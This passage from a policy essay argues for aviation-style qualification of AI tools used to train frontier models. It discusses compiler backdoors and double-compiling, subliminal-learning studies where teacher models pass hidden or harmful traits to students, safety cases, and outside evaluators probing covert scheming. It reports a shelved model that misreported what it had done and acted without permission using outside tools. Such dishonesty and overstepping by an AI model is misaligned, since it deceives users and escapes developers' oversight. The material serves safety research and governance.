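Attackers have since used a version of the idea. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes Win32.Induc, a virus found that year that altered people's compilers for the Delphi language so that every program they compiled carried the virus.

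### Compiling twice to find the change

Wheeler's remedy uses a second compiler, T, to check the suspect compiler, A. The idea comes from a short 1998 posting by Henry Spencer, but Wheeler worked out its assumptions and proved that it works. In the simplest case, A's makers compiled it from its source code, S, with an earlier copy of itself.

1. Compile S with A, and check that the result is identical to A. A compromised compiler passes this step too. Its purpose is to show that the team has recorded every setting and library version, and Wheeler found that organisations often haven't.
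2. Compile S with T, and call the result X. X is made of different machine code from A, because T translates in its own way, but it should do what S says.
3. Compile S again, this time with X, and call the result Y.
4. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If A is a faithful translation of S, then A and X are both translations of S and should give the same output for the same input. A turns S into an exact copy of A, so X should too, and its output, Y, will match A. If A contains Thompson's changes, X doesn't, because T never added them. Y then lacks them too, so it doesn't match A.

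If A's makers used a different compiler to build it, step 2 starts from that compiler's source code instead. Wheeler applied the method to four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry, and a small compiler that contained a deliberate attack, which the method detected.

T can be slow or produce code for another kind of processor, but it has to be free of anything that would affect these particular compilations. The method shows only that A matches its source code, so someone still has to read S. Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs is less of a problem here than it was for coding agents and their checkers. The two compilers have to agree on only one input, and although they could share an ordinary bug, they are extremely unlikely to contain the same self-copying change by accident.

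The compiler that S describes also has to be deterministic, because the method depends on an exact match. Any difference counts as a warning, so engineers don't need to know what a hidden change looks like. If the comparison allowed some differences, an engineer would have to decide which were harmless, and could miss the small amount of code needed to accept a second password.

Wheeler's method was written for compilers and requires an exact match, which makes it unworkable for trained models. A developer who suspects that the first model hid something in the practice problems it wrote for the second could ask an unrelated model to write new problems from the same instructions, then train another copy of the second model on those. Nearly every weight would differ even if neither writer hid anything, because an instruction to write 100,000 practice problems allows an enormous number of acceptable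 sets, whereas the source code S determines exactly what a compiler must output. The comparison would therefore fail every time and show nothing. The developer could compare how the two trained copies behave, but only on the inputs that somebody thinks to try.

A narrower version might work, in which the developer keeps the data fixed, repeats the training on separately built software and hardware, and compares the weights. If the developer had made the training repeatable, matching weights would be good evidence that nobody had tampered with the training software. But both runs would use the same practice problems, so anything hidden in them would affect both.

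### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025; revised version in *Nature*, 2026) that data can carry a trait that nobody deliberately put there. They trained a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The researchers instruct the teacher model to love an animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything other than numbers and separators. They train the student model on the rest, without showing it the instruction about the animal, and then ask for its favourite animal.

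With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time when the teacher preferred owls, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. These figures come from *Los modelos de IA pasan "subliminalmente" rasgos no deseados*, a report by the Spanish news agency EFE on the *Nature* version. The researchers saw large increases across ten animals and trees. They also used teachers that had already learned harmful behaviour, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Some students trained on the remaining numbers still encouraged crime and violence.

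The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that a favourite animal is a very simple trait and that they didn't know how the transfer worked.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) later provided part of the explanation by examining the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. An instruction to love owls shifts these numbers in a roughly constant direction. That shift slightly changes which digits the teacher picks, and a student that learns to copy the digits learns a similar shift. Cancelling the shift in the teacher removed nearly all of its lists' effect on students. A different model represents owls in a different direction, so the same digits are much less likely to teach it anything about owls.

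How much this matters for real training is still disputed. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It depended on the settings of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student model named the wolf 50.4% of the time when given the standing instructions from its training and 12.9% of the time when given none, compared with 8.9% before training.

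*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer when training all the weights. It also found transfer between models that didn't share a base, which had seemed unlikely. The study compared each student with control students, whose teachers had no favourite. The results below are for small Pythia models.

| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those |
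|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Sharing a base model is therefore not necessary, though it makes a very large difference. Some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came only after training that was long enough to damage the student's general language ability, which a developer would normally avoid.

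These results weaken the last row of the earlier table for the three generations. An engineer could read every list of numbers, confirm that each meets its specification and still pass on the teacher's trait. Reading can only check the data against written requirements, and nobody knows how to write a requirement that excludes such traits and that a reader could check. A statistical check might sometimes help. Tang and colleagues built artificial lists that kept only the frequencies of the teacher's numbers, and in Pythia models these still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer. In a second family of models they produced only 5% to 36%, so most of the transfer there depended on something other than the frequencies.

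A teacher model may also pass traits to a student through the grades it gives. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that harmful behaviour passed to a student that trained on its own text while the teacher only scored it. But the teacher in that method scores every word or part of a word. A grader that gives one mark to a finished program passes on far less information, so the finding is only indirect evidence about such graders.

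The most practical precaution, in the spirit of FAQ D.7, is to have a model with a different base write the training data. This should greatly reduce the transfer, but Tang and colleagues' results give no reason to expect that the precaution will always eliminate it. The developer can also examine the student after training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes how to identify an acquired trait from the changes that LoRA training made to the student, without access to the data.

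### How inherited defects could add up

A simple model with invented numbers shows why it matters what fraction of defects each generation inherits. Suppose each generation adds 10 new hidden defects and inherits a fraction *r* of the previous generation's. If one generation has *H* defects, the next has 10 + *rH*. If the first has 10, the *n*th has 10(1 − *r*^*n*)/(1 − *r*). For any *r* below 1, this number approaches 10/(1 − *r*) as *n* grows.

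| Generation | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 19 | 20 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 27.1 | 30 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 65.1 | 100 |
| Eventually | 20 | 100 | No limit |

At *r* = 0.9, a developer that halves the number of new defects per generation lowers the eventual total from 100 to 50. If it instead finds enough old defects to lower *r* to 0.5, the total falls to 20. To reach 20 by writing better code alone, it would have to cut new defects from 10 to 2 per generation. Developers that check only what has changed since the last model can reduce new defects but not *r*, which matters more.

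If the developer removes every inherited defect once but then goes back to its old habits at *r* = 0.9, the total passes 50 again in the seventh generation.

The model assumes that new defects arrive at a steady rate and that every defect has the same chance of surviving. Neither assumption is very realistic. A bug in a script that every generation reuses has an *r* close to 1 until someone finds it, but rewriting the script may remove the bug by accident. Defects may also help create others, as when an AI model trained with a faulty grader learns to write faulty graders.

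The limited evidence on longer chains of models also fits poorly. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of models, each trained on the output of the one before. The score from a probe, which detects the trait inside the model, fell sharply at the first step and much more slowly afterwards. By the tenth generation it was still 0.575 of the original teacher's score, and each doubling of the number of generations lowered it by only about 7%. If defects survived at that rate, the total after ten generations would be about 67, close to the figure for *r* = 0.9, but it would keep growing without limit.

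This experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It followed three selected chains, in which every student started from the same base model, and ten generations are too few to show whether the trait fades away or settles at some level. The trait also no longer showed in the last students' answers when the researchers tested them without standing instructions. A defect that leaves a trace inside a model but never affects its output may do no harm, although the next change to the training could bring it back.

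The assumption of a steady 10 new defects also has a problem. Abdel Sadek and Di Gennaro (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, repeatedly trained a safe model on its own safe answers, with a harmless extra cue each time. The model gave increasingly harmful responses to a range of harmful requests, even though a reviewer of the training text could not have pointed to a defect introduced in any single round.

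A developer could at least measure *r* for one kind of defect. It could give a research copy of one model a harmless trait, such as a fondness for owls, and have that copy prepare data for a small test model in the usual way. It could then measure how much of the trait the test model acquires. The test should also check for related traits, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that student models may acquire one of these instead of the teacher's own. The result would apply only to traits like the one tested, and a bug in a shared script would need a separate measurement.

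## Keeping a qualification valid when the tool changes

A measurement like that would describe one model, which the developer might replace within weeks. Aviation's tools change more slowly, and DO-330 has rules for how much of the old evidence a company may keep when a tool changes.

An authority accepts a tool only for one project, so a company that wants to use it on its next aircraft has to say so in the new project's certification plan and claim the qualification again. Pothon reports that an appendix to DO-330 rules out reusing a qualified tool without any further work, which some companies would like to do. Companies can still reuse much of the evidence, especially if they file the project-specific parts separately. Under DO-178B they often didn't, which Kornecki lists among the reasons reuse was difficult.

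### DO-330's three cases

Suppose a company has qualified a code generator for the low-speed warning and starts work on a second aircraft. It can reuse the evidence unchanged if the generator's version, the data, the operational requirements and the environments are all the same, and if the new project needs the same tool qualification level or a less rigorous one. Evidence from qualifying the generator at TQL-3 for Level C software wouldn't be enough for Level A software, even if the generator hadn't changed.

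The second case is a change in the environment only, such as a new workstation. The company has to show that the machines the tool's developer tested it on still resemble the ones where it will run. The company also works out which of its own checks on the installed tool need repeating.

If the tool itself changes, someone has to do a change impact analysis to find out what needs verifying again. If the vendor corrects the generator's translation rule for timers, for example, its engineers trace the rule to the code that implements it, then look for other code that calls that code or shares data with it. They rerun the tests for everything the correction could affect and keep the old results for the rest. The FAA asks for the same kind of analysis when a company changes older flight software. The analysis must determine how far the change extends, what it affects, and what verification will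 show that the software still does its job.

A qualification can also go out of date because the standard changes. A company modifying software approved under DO-178B can keep its old tool qualification process, even for new tools, if it doesn't claim that the software now satisfies DO-178C. If it does want to make that claim, the FAA's circular AC 20-115D sets these rules for its old tools:

| Tool qualified under DO-178B | What the company has to do |
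|---|---|
| Development tool whose old level matches or exceeds the new TQL | Keep the old process, and analyse the impact of any change |
| Development tool whose old level falls short | Requalify it under DO-330 |
| Verification tool that now needs TQL-5 | Keep the old process. After a change, analyse the impact and verify the tool again, or requalify it |
| Verification tool that now needs TQL-4 | Requalify it under DO-330 |

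The FAA accepts old evidence where the requirements it met were about as demanding as the new ones. Any standard for AI tools would need similar rules, because it would probably change while developers still relied on tools they had qualified under the first edition.

### What counts as a changed AI tool

The requirements for the narrow checker described earlier, a language model that looks for reworded exam problems, would fix its weights, instructions, settings and supporting software. Developers often change these separately.

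| Change | Nearest case in DO-330 |
|---|---|
| New weights | Changed tool |
| New system prompt | Changed tool |
| New permissions | Changed tool, and possibly a different criterion |
| New serving software | Changed environment if the outputs stay identical, otherwise a changed tool |

A model with new weights is a new tool, even if the vendor keeps the model's name. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each job, partly determines what the tool does, as source code does in a conventional tool, even though it looks more like a setting. If the developer adds "ignore problems that only share a topic", the checker may raise fewer false alarms but also miss more reworded problems.

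An agent's permissions determine which files it may change and which commands it may run. Changing them can affect how much harm a wrong answer does, even if the answers stay the same. Suppose the developer lets the checker delete the problems it flags instead of reporting them to an engineer. The checker can now alter the practice set, so it falls under criterion 1 and TQL-5 is no longer enough. The developer therefore has to classify the tool again before deciding what to retest.

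Serving software runs the model and passes requests to it. Replacing it resembles moving a conventional tool to a new workstation, except that small differences in rounding can change a language model's answers. The developer could replay a large sample of old requests and compare the outputs. If they all match exactly, it seems reasonable to treat the replacement as a change of environment. But if the new software stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, the developer has new weights as well.

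### Why retraining means testing everything again

A change impact analysis saves work only if engineers can show that the change leaves part of the tool unaffected. They can do this for a code generator because its rules for timers and addition are in separate pieces of code, with known connections between them. A model's weights don't divide up this way, and even a LoRA adapter can affect answers on any subject. A developer that retrains the checker to improve on date problems can't show that the checker's old results on geometry problems still hold.

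The analysis still works for the ordinary program around the model. If the developer changes the format of the checker's log, engineers can trace the change and confirm that the model receives the same input as before. But if the developer changes the search program that picks the five most similar exam problems, the model would receive different material.

For new weights, the analysis always leads to running every test again. The developer can save some effort by running the old and new versions on, say, last month's 50,000 practice problems and having engineers read only those where the results differ. This finds new mistakes efficiently, but it can't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

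### A new model every seven weeks

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI models into one capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a median time in the lead of about seven weeks.

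A developer's tools change when it adopts its own new models, not when a competitor takes the lead, but the release dates in Epoch AI's table suggest a similar pace. OpenAI released five updates between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, counting the coding model GPT-5.3 Codex. The median gap was seven weeks, compared with about ten weeks for Anthropic's Opus models from 4.1 to 4.8.

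Companies don't seem to publish how long a tool qualification takes. Bush, Oglesby and Bhatt simulated the DO-330 qualification of two sets of tools for NASA, but their project also included two other studies, so its two-year length is a poor guide to how long one real qualification takes. The comparison below therefore uses invented figures. It assumes that a full qualification takes 26 weeks and that a new model appears every seven weeks. Under the last policy, the developer spends 26 weeks preparing a test procedure and getting it accepted, and can then test each new model in a week.

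| Policy | Age of the model in use | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the tool for a year after qualifying it | 26 to 78 weeks | One campaign at a time |
| Requalify every release | 26 to 33 weeks | Three or four campaigns at once |
| Qualify the test procedure and rerun it | 1 to 8 weeks | One week per release after the preparation |

Aircraft companies usually freeze their tools, and the disadvantage of doing so depends on the tool. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 78-week-old model would be about 21 points behind. By comparison, Epoch AI puts the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at around 8 points. Being 21 points behind would be a serious handicap for a coding agent, but it may hardly matter for a checker that already finds nearly all reworded problems, since the index doesn't measure that skill.

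But the material a frozen checker reviews can still change. If the developer has a new model write the practice problems, the checker's data have changed, and DO-330's conditions for unchanged reuse no longer hold. The new model may reword exam problems in ways the old one never did. The developer would have to test the frozen checker again whenever it changed the model that writes the problems.

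Requalifying every release would keep the qualified model from falling further behind the newest one, but the developer would pay for more than seven qualification campaigns a year, and every model would be at least six months old before it could be used. Each would then be in use for only seven weeks before the next replaced it.

Rerunning an agreed test looks like the best policy for a narrow checker. The developer would build the test once and run it on every version of the tool. Pothon's account of DO-330 doesn't mention approving future versions in advance, so the authority would have to agree to the procedure and its pass mark as part of the plan. The procedure would also have to fix the checker's permissions and the kind of material it may check.

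It seems essential that testers use new problems each time, because old ones may end up in a model's training data, and that they count every attempt. A checker that misses 1% of reworded problems has about a 5% chance of finding all 300 in a test. If the developer tries ten such checkers, each on 300 new problems, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reporting only the pass would make the test look much stricter than it was.

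This policy can't rescue a coding agent that writes unchecked code, because test results alone aren't enough from TQL-4 upward.

### Earning more credit through use

A company can also collect evidence while it uses a tool. DO-178B calls this product service history, meaning an unbroken period in which the software runs in a known environment and people record its failures. Ferrell and Ferrell (2002), in *Software Service History Handbook*, a research report for the FAA, list six things that determine whether an authority should accept such a record:

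- how well the company controls versions of the software
- how effectively people report problems
- how stable and mature the software is
- how closely past conditions match the new ones
- the actual error rate
- the effect of any modifications.

Ferrell and Ferrell call the method simple in theory but "extremely problematic" in practice. A group working on air traffic systems tried to set a minimum length of service for each level of criticality but couldn't agree. The proposals came from research on software reliability, a field that some people didn't consider mature.

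Pothon thinks service history may be more useful for tools than for flight software. His staged route from TQL-5 to TQL-4, described earlier, relies on records showing that the other checks never found an error.

How much those records show depends on how good the other checks were. Suppose an engineer also looks for reworded problems after the AI checker has finished, and finds none in a year. If she would notice half of them, there were probably no more than four, because with five she would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one. If she would notice only one in twenty, there could plausibly have been as many as 58. A developer should therefore measure her detection rate before using her results to justify ending her checks.

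### Giving an agent more autonomy on its record

A developer may follow similar reasoning with a coding agent. She approves every command at first, finds after some weeks that she has hardly refused any, and lets the agent run most commands without asking. This can be sensible, since constant approval requests waste time and people stop reading them carefully. But a low refusal rate doesn't show how many bad commands she would have recognised. To drop a check in aviation, by contrast, a company has to name the check, show what it found while the tool was in use, and get the authority's agreement.

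An agent that works constantly may still have a short record of verified work. An agent that does 100 jobs a day completes 4,900 in seven weeks. If engineers carefully check 100 of these and find no faults, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. The other 4,800 jobs add little evidence, because errors in them may have gone unnoticed.

The record also comes from a time when the agent had less freedom. If the agent couldn't delete files, its record doesn't show whether it will delete the wrong ones once it can. Similarly, a record on easy, familiar jobs doesn't show how the agent will handle harder or unfamiliar ones. A developer can reduce the risk by granting one new permission at a time, starting where mistakes are easy to undo, and by continuing to check a random sample of the work.

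When the developer installs new weights, the agent's record belongs to a tool that is no longer in use. An aviation company might keep relying on a tool's record by analysing the effect of the modification, but no such analysis can show that a retrained model will behave as before. The developer should withdraw the extra permissions until the new version has passed the tests and built up some record of its own.

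The test procedure's track record can still carry over when the tool changes. If eight releases in a row pass and then work well, that is some evidence that the procedure detects bad ones. But after eight successes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of passing releases that turn out badly is still 31%. At one release every seven weeks, eight releases take more than a year.

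## Who accepts the evidence, and who could demand it of AI developers

Aircraft companies qualify their tools because they can't do business without the aviation authority's approval. In the United States, an airline may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has issued a type certificate for the design and an airworthiness certificate for the individual aircraft. DO-330 is voluntary, but a company that claims credit for a tool and can't support the claim has to do the missing verification some other way before it gets its certificate, perhaps while customers wait.

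The company also has to name the tools it wants to rely on early, in its certification plan, so the authority can object before the team has used them for years. According to the FAA's circular, the company sends certain documents to the certification office and makes the rest, including the tool qualification data, available on request. If the FAA chooses not to take part in these exchanges, the company can treat its objectives for dealing with the authority as met once it has produced the documents. A company may therefore qualify a tool without any FAA engineer reading the evidence, though it can't be sure nobody will ask for it.

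### Company employees who act for the authority

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, and American law lets it delegate some of the work. At a large manufacturer, a unit of the company's own employees examines evidence and approves it on the FAA's behalf. These delegates know the product well, but the company pays and promotes them.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed how this arrangement can fail. The flight-control software, MCAS, followed its requirements, which let it act on a single sensor. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser on the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, compared with 0.6 degrees in the original design. The crashes are evidence about requirements and oversight rather than tool qualification, because even a perfect code generator would have turned these requirements into the same behaviour.

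The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report on the aircraft in 2020. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that at least four of Boeing's delegates knew about this test and did not tell the FAA. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegates who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

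The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing hadn't sent certification documents detailing the 2016 change to the FAA, and that key FAA certification engineers didn't know about the change. The FAA had delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans at first and 79 by November 2016. Boeing's unit had roughly 1,500 members, while the FAA office that oversaw it had a little over 40 people, or about one for every 36 members.

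In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each delegate individually, barred companies from interfering with delegates' work, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs. Congress kept delegation, probably because the FAA could not have replaced it. An authority for AI would face the same shortage of experts from the start, and would have fewer staff than the FAA who could tell when a delegate was wrong.

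### Laws that could include tool qualification

Companies do not need any authority's approval to train a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) or use it internally, so a developer has no certificate to lose if its tools are unqualified. Several laws now require developers to describe how they manage risk, and some of these laws could include a duty to qualify tools.

Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, signed by the governor in July 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must also address risks from the internal use of frontier models. A version of the bill from before the signing, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines catastrophic risk to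 cover a model's development as well as its deployment. A coding agent that writes the next model's training code could fall within both provisions.

Developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift away from relying on developers' own documents. However, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the audits check whether a company complies with its own standards. An auditor could therefore check that a developer had qualified its tools only if the developer's framework promised it would. The legislature could close this gap by adding tools to the list of subjects a framework must cover, which makes Illinois the most practical place to start.

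Illinois will require developers to have a framework and an audit from 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). At one new model every seven weeks, a developer could replace its tools about eight times between December 2026 and that date. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires safety frameworks and incident reports but no independent audit. Like the Illinois law, the Act could cover tool qualification if a developer included it in its framework, but nobody outside the company would routinely check. California's 2025 law has the same limitation.

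Two other California bills, introduced in 2025, concern the people who would check AI developers' work. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have had some protection from lawsuits. A designated body could have made tool qualification a condition of certification, so the bill could have imposed that requirement without mentioning it. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. It couldn't impose the requirement by itself, but any law that did would need competent auditors.

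The European Commission has stronger powers, and since August 2026 it has been able to use them to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, ask for access to source code, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The documentation must describe the training process and where the data came from. The Commission could therefore ask which AI systems generated the training data, and could encourage tool qualification through the code of practice that developers use to show compliance.

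The Act is weaker on timing, because it generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written for the European and Californian laws, shows how one developer interprets its duties. Its risk process covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal models only in some cases where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. An internal model that writes faulty training code by mistake would seem to fall outside that process.

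The White House accord of September 2026 has no legal force. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that six companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could make tool qualification one of its internal controls, but nobody could force it to.

A court could also impose conditions on a single company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Florida's attorney general has asked for an emergency order halting ChatGPT's development until it has guardrails approved by a third party. A judge or a settlement could in principle require evidence about tools, but litigation would be a poor way to write a technical standard for the whole industry.

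### Safety cases for training runs

Some of the developers' proposals come closer to aviation's procedure than the laws do. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Unlike DO-178C, a safety case has to explain why its evidence is enough.

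The idea of writing safety cases for training as well as release dates back to at least 2024, when *Safety cases for frontier AI* argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and counted training as development. OpenAI added a set of working procedures, which Bu Shuqing describes for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

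Under these procedures, the team responsible for a run writes the safety case. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the case, assesses the risk separately and writes a dissent, which the first team has to answer. Then a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

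The written dissent is a good idea that other developers could easily copy. It provides some of the independence that DO-178C requires for its most important checks, and it records what the critic looked at. The reviewers with a veto resemble Boeing's delegates, except that they have no duty to an outside authority. All three work for the company that wants the run to continue.

Several of the guidelines cover the same tools as this comparison, calling for reviews of training data, repairs to faulty practice tasks and adjustments to graders. Under another, reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, developers should be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, so that they can undo the effects. A company would need a record of which model produced what, and it could use the same record to decide which tools need qualifying.

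But the guidelines are mainly about models that misbehave during training, for example by cheating or escaping. Even a perfectly obedient agent can leave reworded exam problems in a practice set. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. An agent that helps employees write training code is an internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews for that stage, which are also mainly about containing and monitoring the model.

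No one can yet write a complete safety case for a frontier model. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says researchers don't know how to state a case's main claim or how far evaluation results generalise. A case for one narrow tool avoids some of this difficulty because its claim can be as simple as a maximum miss rate.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that internal tests can stop a release. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even where that might be unsafe. OpenAI probably gave something up by shelving the model, so the decision is better evidence of good faith than a published promise.

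Withdrawing the model from release was still OpenAI's own decision, and it concerned a product. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further training. The withdrawal doesn't settle whether the company may use the model's output to build other models, which is the question tool qualification is meant to settle.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. OpenAI signed its first agreements with four organisations on 16 November (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

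| Organisation | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

Transluce's work is closest to tool qualification because it assesses a checker that OpenAI relies on. Transluce has six weeks and will see some of the safety case documents, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

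Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of what Altman promised. The evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain employees. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms, saying that the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. They have a dispute with their former employer, but the published terms support much of what they say.

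OpenAI has proposed common capability thresholds, and developers would have to prove that they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026) notes that the proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce the thresholds or what role governments would have. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify the figures the company has published because they come from internal code.

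Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. It could write the technical document, as RTCA does for aviation, but it would need a government to recognise the result.

### An illustrative rule

Nobody seems to have proposed tool qualification for AI systems that automate AI research. The nearest ideas are EASA's statement about AI-based tools in aviation, the audits of human understanding that Bodkin and colleagues suggest, and OpenAI's guideline on tracing what a misaligned model produced. The rule below therefore only illustrates how short such a duty could be.

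1. Before a frontier training run starts, the developer gives the authority a list of the AI tools whose output will affect the model or the tests of it. For each use, the list says who verifies the output in full, or that nobody does.
2. Where nobody does, the developer keeps a written statement of what the tool must do, and test results showing that it does this at least as well as the work it replaces. Without these, the developer marks the use as unqualified, and a named executive accepts the risk in writing.
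3. When a tool changes, its test results lapse until the developer has repeated the tests.
4. An assessor approved by the authority may see all the evidence, choose new tests and report to the authority without the developer's consent.

The second clause is deliberately weaker than DO-330. Nobody can produce the evidence DO-330 requires for a language model whose code goes unverified, so a strict rule would prohibit much of what developers do now. I think a better first step is to permit unqualified tools but require the company to list them, since outsiders currently can't find out which tools they are.

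For the imaginary developer's code-repair model, part of the list might look like this:

| Tool and use | Entry in the list |
|---|---|
| Agent that writes the script to remove exam problems | An engineer compares the whole script with the requirement |
| Model that looks for reworded exam problems | Nobody verifies it. It found 300 of 300 in an outside test, and the engineers found 285 |
| Model that writes practice problems | Unqualified. Engineers read 300 of 100,000 |
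| AI grader used in training | Unqualified. Nobody has measured its error rate |

An assessor with one week to spend would know to start with the grader.

### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of assessors

Developers would object to the cost first. Suppose a run uses ten tools whose output nobody verifies. Preparing each tool's test takes two people 26 weeks, and repeating it at each new release takes them one week. Preparing all ten tests then takes 520 person-weeks, or ten people for a year. With a release every seven weeks, repeating the tests occupies about three people. These figures are invented, but a company that trains frontier models could afford even several times as much.

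Delay is a more serious problem, because a competitor that skips the tests can move sooner. OpenAI has accepted some delay. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's new controls add substantial overhead, and that the company stops a process if staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. OpenAI also argues that shared standards would keep careful companies from being put at a competitive disadvantage. That is a good reason to put the duty in a law that covers every large developer.

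A list of tools could also reveal how a company trains its models. That is a fair reason not to publish the evidence, but it doesn't justify hiding it from the authority. Ansys lets the authority inspect the evidence for its code generator at Ansys's own offices, and an AI developer could do the same. Keeping the evidence in one place would also leave fewer copies to steal. The assessor's report could stay confidential.

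The shortage of assessors is harder to solve. Apollo's first assignment takes 24 person-months at one company. One such assessment at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would occupy 12 people for a year. That is a fairly small number, but they would need to understand frontier training, and the developers are competing to hire the same people.

Checking compliance with the illustrative rule would take less expertise than reviewing a full safety case, because an assessor can rerun a test with 300 new problems without judging everything a model might do. The authority could still come to rely on delegates inside the companies. If so, it should choose them itself, protect them from pressure, and employ enough engineers to repeat some of their work. EASA advises aviation authorities to ask early which AI evidence they can review directly and which may need independent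 assessment. An AI authority should decide this before it delegates any work.

### Whether the rule would become a formality

Companies might also produce the documents without making their tools better. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in autumn 2026. In an essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he says that people need to look deeper than specific rules or laws and talk about culture. The certification of the 737 MAX supports his point. Boeing had delegates and safety analyses, but employees who knew about a dangerous test result still didn't report it.

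The rule's best protection is that a tool can fail its test. A developer could say "we review our graders carefully" about almost any practice, but a grader that passes 12 of 40 faulty repairs has a measured problem. The assessor must choose the faulty repairs, because a developer could pick ones that are easy to catch. The assessor should also check that the written statement of the tool's job covers what the tool really does, since a developer could define the job so narrowly that the tool is sure to pass.

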